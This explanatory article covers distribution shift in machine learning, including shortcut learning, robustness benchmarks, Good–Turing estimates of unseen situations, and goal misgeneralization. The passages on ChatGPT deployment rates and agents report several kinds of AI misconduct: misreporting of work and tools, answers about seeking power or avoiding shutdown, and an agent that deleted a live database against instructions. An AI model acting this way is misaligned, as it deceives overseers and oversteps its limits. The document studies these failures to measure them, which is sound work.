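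Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut*. It gives right answers in training and testing, then fails where it no longer goes with the right answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and they point to related problems in comparative psychology and education. (A model can also stay competent in new conditions and pursue the wrong goal, which is a separate problem.)

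### Error under P and error under Q

Let P be the distribution that training examples come from, and Q the distribution that deployment examples come from. A model f has an expected error under each:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the part they set aside. Those test examples also come from P, so the score is good evidence about R_P but no direct evidence about R_Q.

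A little algebra connects the two:

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y)·ℓ = Σ P(x, y)·[Q(x, y)/P(x, y)]·ℓ = E_P[(Q/P)·ℓ]

A model's error on the deployment distribution Q equals its error on the training distribution P with each example weighted by Q/P. If a kind of example is five times as common in deployment as in training, each such example counts five times as much.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Half of the patients in the training data are ill. Most of the ill patients were too weak to leave the ward, so staff used a portable scanner, while most of the healthy patients walked to a fixed scanner in the clinic. The two scanners produce slightly different images. The model could learn to classify patients as ill whenever their image comes from the portable scanner. It could also learn a rule based on the lungs, which would be wrong for 15% of patients in every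 group. After the model's release, the hospital starts assigning patients to scanners at random.

| Scanner and patient | Share under P | Share under Q | Q/P | Scanner rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, ill | 45% | 25% | 0.56 | right |
| Portable, healthy | 5% | 25% | 5 | wrong |
| Fixed, ill | 5% | 25% | 5 | wrong |
| Fixed, healthy | 45% | 25% | 0.56 | right |

Under P, the scanner rule is wrong for 5% + 5% = 10% of patients, compared with 15% for the lung rule. Patients with a portable-scanner image and healthy-looking lungs make up 11% of the training data (6.75% ill and 4.25% healthy), so "ill" is still the better answer for them. With only these two cues, the model with the lowest possible error under P gives exactly the same answers as the scanner rule.

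Under Q, the scanner rule's error is 5 × 5% + 5 × 5% = 50%, no better than a coin flip, while the lung rule's error is still 15%. If the developers had known Q, they could have weighted the training examples by Q/P, and the lung rule would have had the lower error. But a tenth of the images would then carry half the weight, so chance differences in that tenth would affect the result much more.

If the hospital buys a third scanner, images from it have zero probability under P, so the ratio Q/P has a zero in the denominator and reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples. If a fifth of deployment images come from the new scanner and the lung rule keeps its 15% error on the others, its total error could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. More data from P would not narrow that range. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) makes the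 same distinction. Reweighting works when the training inputs cover the deployment inputs, and the paper's extension to other cases needs some examples from the uncovered region.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They also trained a model to identify which of these two sources an image came from, and it made 14 mistakes on more than 30,000 images.

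Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple rule could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH, so this rule ranks 73% of pairs correctly. It ties on another 25%, where both images come from the same hospital. Its AUC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86, and they measured 0.861 on their test images.

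The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Recognizing which hospital an image came from can't help a model tell ill patients from healthy ones within that hospital, so the combined score greatly overstated how well the model read lungs. On images from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

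To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the model scored higher at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

Still, the shortcut may have misled people about the model more than it hurt the model's performance elsewhere. In Indiana, the model trained on data from both hospitals scored higher than the two trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, but both scored lower at each other's hospital, dropping from 0.750 to 0.695 and from 0.802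 to 0.717.

### Many models with the same test score

Training selects the scanner rule because its error under P is lower. Often, though, no single rule is clearly better under P. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with practically the same error under P. This is harmless if those models also agree under Q, but they may not.

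An epidemic is a simple example of how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. In the first weeks, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days the infection lasts. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so early case counts can't be used to distinguish the two epidemics. In the standard model, the first peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%.

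D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated versions. In another experiment, the scores of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test.

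*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares different model designs instead of different seeds. It covers five kinds of reasoning model trained on the same problems, with depths from 3 to 6. One that wrote out its reasoning did well within that range but did worst of all on problems with depths from 7 to 12.

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied much less on a natural shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, their accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But any two copies gave different answers on 51% of the photographs, compared with about 25% on ImageNet photographs from the same categories. Part of this disagreement arises because there are many possible wrong answers. Still, the results suggest that how often such a model will fail is easier to predict than which inputs it will fail on.

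### What the ImageNet tests found

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that even a very mild shift can lower accuracy a lot. They collected new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had online workers label them under the original instructions. The new test sets contained 10,000 photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

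When Recht and colleagues tested models on new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newest models generally lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If a decade of competition had tuned the models to the old test photographs, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, because the models scored nearly as well as they had originally when tested on only the easiest candidate photographs.

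Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked what would close such gaps. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used unmodified photographs from other sources, and others used synthetic changes such as noise, blur or adversarial alterations. Since better models tend to do better everywhere, they measured *effective robustness*:

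ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is the accuracy after the shift, and β (unrelated to the epidemic's β) gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with that standard score.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial alterations. Of the remedies tested, only larger and more diverse training sets helped across several natural shifts, and they did not help reliably. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on the re-collected test, where an ordinary model would have lost 8.6. Another model trained with the same images was no more robust than expected. The gains were much larger on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where effective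 robustness reached 29 points.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy after a shift often rises with accuracy before it, almost in a straight line once the axes are rescaled. For 162 models that classified satellite images, accuracy before the shift accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on later images from the worst-performing region. The pattern held for old and new kinds of model, and for small and large training sets. For shifts like these, developers can improve a model's accuracy after the shift by improving its accuracy before it.

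But this linear relationship does not always hold. Miller and colleagues also tested models that look for tumours in tissue images. Among the models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. No one could tell from the familiar-hospital scores which of these models would work at the new hospital.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

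Modern language models train on so much text that it is hard to name an input that is clearly outside it, but the conditions in which they are used still change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new dialects, laws, tools and programming interfaces among these changes.

There is good evidence that models' knowledge carries over to new questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. The best scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing exam, compared with 87% for human experts and 60.2% for Codex, an OpenAI model, in 2022. To see whether models had memorised the questions, they gave twelve of the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest could do this for about one question in four, and every model's correct answers were mostly to questions it could not reconstruct.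 On a newer set of clinical cases, which may just be harder, the six larger models scored an average of 7.7 points lower than on the licensing exam, and the six smaller ones 12.3 points lower.

When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Guessing explains only a little of this drop. A model that knew 76% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score about 82%, so losing the chance to guess should lower its score by about 6 points, not 31. People would probably show some of the remaining drop too, since options let them rule out wrong answers. Even so, the exam scores overstate how well these models would answer a doctor who offers no options.

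*Green Shielding* (2026) tests changes closer to ordinary use, such as patients who leave things out. Accuracy on licensing-exam questions fell from 59.9% to 38.0% when the symptom history was missing. A human doctor would do worse without the history too, so this drop isn't purely a fault in the model. Accuracy also fell, to 49.2%, when the user mentioned a misleading belief, which is harder to excuse.

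Some abilities hold up well. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that distracting changes to the story in medical cases altered only about 5% of four frontier models' urgency judgments. When the changes introduced contradictions, three of the models changed between 6% and 15% of their judgments, and GPT-5 changed more. In 5 of 40 cases, GPT-5 was the only model to abandon a correct answer.

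*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), the largest study here of real changes in use, used real conversations with OpenAI models to train 81 smaller models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It compared models trained on prompts from certain months, places or groups of users with models trained on prompts from the setting where both were tested. The models unfamiliar with the setting lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed. These figures don't measure drops in accuracy, because a model can lose most comparisons by giving slightly less suitable answers each time. They show that familiarity with the users helps, but not how badly an unfamiliar model fails.

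Controlled tests can still produce very large drops in performance. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained language models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.94 with the familiar pattern and 0.40 when the same fact appeared in another area's pattern. The model with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.93 to 0.42, so greater size did not prevent the drop. However, the researchers had deliberately built this shortcut into the training data. When they looked for a similar effect in Llama-4-Maverick, a large model already in use, its score on one test of logical inference fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

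The coverage of training data can matter more than its quantity. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), one model trained on puzzles with small grids solved 68.5% of small puzzles and 24.3% of large ones. The same design trained on large grids solved 65% of large puzzles and 51.4% of small ones. Both versions were trained on the same number of examples of each kind of puzzle.

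### Images and medicine in 2025 and 2026

Medical imaging shows the limits of broader training. Developers train large pathology models, called foundation models, on huge collections of tissue images and then adapt them to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines ten of these models and finds that all of them strongly encode which medical centre an image came from. When the models got a cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with others from the same centre.

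More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises work by Kömen and colleagues, who gave 20 pathology models robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Scores tended to rise with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69), but no model was fully robust. Developers can also remove a known shortcut directly. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a pathology model whose images initially revealed the hospital with an AUC of 0.948. Adaptation reduced this to 0.579, not far above chance, though the review warns that removing such information may also remove something medically useful.

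Adding training data can also create a shortcut. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a breast-cancer model with an AUC of 0.737 on its own screening programme. Adding abnormal images from two outside collections lowered this to 0.620. Since the added images were all abnormal, any feature that identified their source also predicted the label, much as the hospital did for pneumonia.

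Some models lose much more performance than others when used on new patients. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution, some of whom came later. Six recent models in the 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* had only slightly lower AUC and accuracy on outside data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears.

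Nobody knows how typical either result is, because most developers don't check. According to *From promise to practice*, a 2025 review of AI for abdominal scans, fewer than a fifth of more than 220 validation studies used outside data. Developers are starting to check more often. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists evaluations across independent populations for conditions such as lung nodules and kidney injury, and in screening programmes for diabetic eye disease with tens of thousands of patients.

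Removing a shortcut may reduce accuracy where the shortcut still works. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports on a text classifier that learned to use a cue about actors. It scored 0.870 when the cue was right, 0.759 when it was absent and 0.574 when it was misleading. A model trained with a method designed to ignore such cues scored 0.726, 0.716 and 0.671 in the same three cases. Its scores vary less, but their average is lower, so a developer who looks only at the average would choose the model with the shortcut.

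### Natural failures and adversarial inputs

Natural failures are easier to find than adversarial ones because random sampling can reveal them. If a kind of failure happens on one input in a thousand in ordinary use, then 3,000 randomly chosen inputs will include at least one such failure 95% of the time. Testers can find it by collecting inputs from real use and checking the answers, without understanding the model or guessing its weakness.

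An adversarial input may be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. A typical small colour image has 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 values. There are 2^150,528 ways to raise or lower every value by one step, a number with more than 45,000 digits. An attacker can calculate a pattern of changes that alters the model's answer, but camera noise would almost never produce one.

Adversarial inputs are also more specific to one model. In a mathematical analysis of simple neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues found a small shift that tripled the error of the network they aimed it at but barely affected another network with the same test error. The re-collected ImageNet photographs, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of every model that Recht and colleagues tested. This difference is one reason training against adversarial alterations did little to improve accuracy on those photographs.

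ImageNet-A is an in-between case. Researchers built it by collecting ordinary photographs and keeping the ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so its images were selected for causing failures, but any user might take a similar photograph. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near zero on it, while among stronger models each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Photographs that one model gets wrong are therefore not necessarily hard for a slightly better one.

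Sampling finds natural failures only if the samples come from Q. Before release, developers often have only P, and in the pneumonia example, sampling even a million more images from P would still show an error of 10% for the scanner rule. Once the hospital changes how it uses its scanners, checking 20 images should be enough to reveal the failure, since about 10 answers would be wrong instead of 2.

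Checking a model's answers takes work, because the model doesn't crash when it misses a case of pneumonia. Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy after a shift without checking its answers, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that these methods fail on data with strong shortcuts, where a warning would be most useful. Checking 20 images is enough only because the scanner rule fails so often. If a failure affected one patient in 10,000, staff would have to check about 30,000 images to have the same 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

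## How often deployment brings situations never seen before

Checking a model's answers can reveal a failure only after the situation that causes it has come up. Some situations come up every day, but others may not come up for years. Most open-ended jobs involve so many rare situations that together they make up a noticeable share of use. Engineers call these rare situations the *long tail*. For example, an online shop's assistant gets thousands of requests to change a delivery address, but perhaps only one from a customer whose street was renamed after the order.

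The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next input is of a kind the system has not received before. We can estimate it well without data on those kinds, using only the kinds that have come up exactly once.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has logged a million requests and sorted them into kinds, and 2,000 of the kinds appear only once. Take one request out of the log at random. The chance that it was the only one of its kind is 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%, and in that case it would be new to anyone who had seen only the other 999,999. The next request to arrive is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being new is also about 0.2%. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*:

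unseen mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

At ten million requests a day, 0.2% is 20,000 requests of kinds that are not in the log. Some of these requests will be of the same kind, so there are fewer than 20,000 new kinds.

The algebra is short. If kind i has probability p_i, the chance that it is absent from n observations is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected unseen mass is

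U(n) = Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^n

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n + 1 observations is (n + 1)·Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^n. Dividing by n + 1 gives U(n) again. This holds however many kinds exist and however common each is. With 2,000 kinds seen exactly once, chance would usually shift the estimate by only a few percent of its value.

### How fast the unseen mass falls

The estimate applies to the current log. As the log grows, the unseen mass falls at a rate that depends on the shape of the tail.

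If the i-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the tenth kind is a hundred times rarer than the first. After n requests, the log contains most of the kinds with a frequency above 1/n, which are those up to a rank of about √n. The kinds beyond that rank together make up about 1/√n of requests, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the share of requests that belong to unseen kinds only tenfold. With the constants included, that share is 0.069% after a million requests and 0.0069% after a hundred million.

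Under this tail, about half of the kinds in the log will have appeared only once, no matter how long the log gets, so developers will have just one example of each to learn from.

If the frequencies fall as 1/i^s for some other s above 1, the unseen mass falls as n^−(1 − 1/s), so small differences in s greatly change how fast it falls.

| Frequency of the i-th kind | Reduction in unseen mass from 100 times the data | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
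|---|---|---|
| 1/i³ | 22-fold | 32 times as much |
| 1/i² | 10-fold | 100 times as much |
| 1/i^1.5 | 4.6-fold | 1,000 times as much |
| 1/i^1.25 | 2.5-fold | 100,000 times as much |

If each kind of situation were rarer than the one before by a fixed percentage, the unseen mass would follow the k/t law for software faults, and a hundred times the data would cut it about a hundredfold. Developers can tell roughly which case they are in by estimating the unseen mass from a random hundredth of the log and again from the whole log. If the estimates are 2% and 0.2%, the frequencies of the rare kinds fall roughly as 1/i², where i is a kind's rank from most to least common.

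### New kinds, and where one kind ends

If the set of possible kinds of situation is fixed, enough data will eventually cover all of it. With 10,000 equally common kinds, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is 37% after 10,000 observations, 0.005% after 100,000 and practically zero after a million. Some software comes close to this. Bishop's reactor program had 140 reachable pieces of code, and using it in new ways could not add more.

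New kinds of request keep appearing after a program is deployed. Suppose the shop's country passes a new customs law, and 1% of the next day's requests are about it. The estimate from the log is still 0.2%, but the true unseen mass is now about 1.2%, and more logging before the law passed would not have helped. The estimate assumes that the next request comes from the same distribution as the log, and natural shift breaks that assumption. If new kinds keep arriving, the unseen mass stops falling at a level that depends on how fast they arrive, however long the log is. One way to check for this is to measure the share of last week's requests whose kind is absent from all earlier weeks. If that share is well above the estimate from the earlier weeks, new kinds are arriving.

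The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every different wording is a separate kind, perhaps 700,000 of the million requests appear once, and the estimate is 70%. If the kinds are 20 broad topics, every topic appears thousands of times and the estimate is zero. Both estimates are correct for the kinds they use. To predict failures, we would want each kind to contain situations in which the model behaves similarly, but people often discover those kinds only after the model fails. The hospital in the pneumonia example had no reason to treat "ill patient, fixed scanner" as a separate kind until someone knew about the scanner shortcut.

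### An unseen situation is not yet a failure

Some people take the long tail as a reason to think that AI failures will never run out. The main reply is that models generalise. The best classifier still got 72% of the re-collected ImageNet photographs right. What matters is the unseen mass U multiplied by the probability of failure on a new kind, f_new. With f_old for the probability of failure on a familiar kind,

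failure rate = U·f_new + (1 − U)·f_old

The long tail is mostly a problem for systems that already work well. Suppose U is 0.2%, and the model fails on 5% of requests of new kinds and 0.1% of requests of familiar kinds. Per million requests, new kinds then cause 100 failures and familiar kinds cause 998, so the developers should probably focus on the familiar kinds. If they reduce the failure rate on familiar kinds to one in 100,000, those kinds will cause about 10 failures per million requests, while new kinds will still cause 100.

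A better model can lower f_new without more deployment data, which is the strongest reason for optimism about the tail. However, f_new may rise as the log grows, because the kinds of situation still missing from a very long log are the rarest, and these may also tend to be the strangest. In that case, the product of f_new and U falls more slowly than U does.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

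In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each request comes to causing one particular failure, without listing kinds of situations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get an acceptable answer once and an unacceptable one the next time. Each request therefore has its own probability of failure, which a tester can estimate even if the failure never appears in the test.

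The method extrapolates from the ten requests with the highest failure probabilities to a larger number of requests. In effect, it assumes that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest failure probability is 10^−6 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 requests, and repeating the step gives about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

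Rare failures can also add up when no single request is especially risky. If 100,000 requests each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Most of the tests in the paper concern people trying to extract dangerous instructions, but one set involves no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was undesirable, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of the bad answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

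The forecasts were less accurate when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need them. In these cases, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18, and forecasts of how many prompts would make the model choose the bad answer were typically off by a factor of 11. The simpler method was typically off by a factor of more than 10,000, so accuracy depends heavily on modeling the tail correctly.

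The questions were artificial, and a model may behave differently in open-ended work. The test and deployment requests also came from the same distribution, so the results show how well one can forecast from a small number of requests to a large number, but not from old conditions to new ones.

### Rates of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT

OpenAI has measured how often its models misbehave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of four successive models, and an AI grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

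With GPT-5.4, the most recent of the four, 322 answers per 100,000 presented something as true although the model's own reasoning indicated that it was false. In 259 per 100,000, the model claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. About 3.7 per 100,000 gave unsafe help with self-harm, which would be 370 answers a day if the model gave ten million.

The researchers give rates for all four models for nine kinds of disallowed content. Six of them are in this table, per 100,000 answers.

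| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, six of the nine rates rose and three fell. Of the full 20 behaviours, 13 became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, some only slightly, and 7 became less common. False statements about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. The rates did not generally decline, as they would if failures were running out. But each release is a new model, so the figures do not come from a single system being repaired over time.

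For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it did from one model to the next. Changes in what users asked may explain part of this, but OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those months.

The researchers' forecasting method gives a cleaner comparison. They take real conversations with an old model, delete its last answer and have a new model write a replacement. They tested GPT-5.4 this way on conversations recorded under GPT-5.2 and then on conversations recorded under GPT-5.4 itself. Only the users' side changed, and no behaviour's rate differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. This modest difference is one of the few direct measurements of how a few months of natural shift affect a deployed language model.

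Much older conversations were also fairly informative. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to much weaker models. These forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. This supports the view that models carry their behaviour over to new requests fairly well. They caution that the result is not evidence about sudden changes, such as a model gaining an ability that people start using in new ways.

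The study also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found one in total across the four deployments. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. An automated review of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. A similar review of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. If such a review catches everything that happens at least ten times, it very probably rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than 1 in 35,000 answers. At ten million answers a day, a kind just below that limit would still occur nearly 300 times a day. The categories are also so broad that few new behaviours would fall outside them. For example, "lying about tools" covers both inventing a result and misreporting a real one, with any tool.

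OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The data also exclude business customers, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files, so they probably miss many unusual inputs.

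There are fewer figures for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In simulations based on 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But OpenAI reports that in a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, five months of monitoring tens of millions of internal coding runs produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

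### Agents that fail only some of the time

Good–Turing counts a kind of situation as seen once it has appeared in the log, but one success is weak evidence that an agent will keep handling that kind well. An agent that fails at a task once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of passing five tests in a row.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice, leaving only accidental differences such as rounding errors and server load. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used the 26 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors.

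An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Over five runs, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. An agent that goes from failing every run to succeeding in three out of five becomes more accurate but less consistent, so the score can stay flat while failures become rarer.

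Consistency was part of an overall reliability score that also covered robustness and how well the agents judged their own chances of success. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures and changes to data formats, which are mild natural shifts. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded, though the newest models improved modestly. The newest models also broke the customer-service rules much less often. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. These results are useful for ordinary tasks, but fewer than 200 tasks provide very little information about the long tail.

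### Incident lists without exposure

Rabanser and colleagues mention several well-known incidents, including one in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Public lists now collect many such cases, and their growth can look like evidence that AI systems are becoming less reliable. The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

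A list of incidents can't show on its own whether the failure rate is rising or falling, because the share of failures that people report can change. Suppose a list gains 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, while use grows fivefold. If people report the same share of failures in both years, the failure rate has fallen by 60%. If the reported share has dropped to a fifth of what it was, perhaps because such failures are no longer news, the failure rate has doubled.

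Exposure and the reported share are usually unavailable. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, a widely used public list, draws mainly on news reports, and that companies often keep their own reliability data private. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) concludes that incident reports without exposure can be used to classify causes but not to estimate rates. Tests of self-driving cars are an exception because companies record the miles driven. For agents, Pan and colleagues propose recording hours of work or tool calls, along with the versions of the model and its tools. They found no public collection of field records that includes this information.

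The Good–Turing estimate works on an incident list even without data on how much the systems were used, because it needs only the number of incidents and the number of kinds that appear once. If 300 out of 1,000 incidents are the only ones of their kind, the next reported incident has about a 30% chance of being a new kind. This estimate applies only to reported incidents, not to failures in general. A list based on news reports probably makes failures look more varied than they are, because journalists prefer new stories to repeats of old ones.

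## When a model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal

A model may keep all its skill in new conditions but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and they call the unintended goal a *proxy goal*. A single proxy goal may cause failures in hundreds of different situations, so we can't count the causes of failures by sorting them into kinds.

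Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning. A system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward.

### Competence, reward and goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could fail in two different ways. The agent moved through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and earned a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. In training it often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow this partner.

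When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent following the partner received the penalties as input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

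Shah and colleagues say a model misgeneralizes its goal if its behaviour in the new conditions fits some other goal and the model could still achieve the intended one, for example after a little extra training. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from the problem of a badly written reward, where the unwanted behaviour scores highly. For example, if the designers had rewarded every touch of a sphere regardless of order, an agent might have scored very well by circling one sphere forever. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the unwanted behaviour scores poorly on it.

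Both can happen to the same system, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question, because its training contained few harmful questions. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

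### The coin at the end of the level

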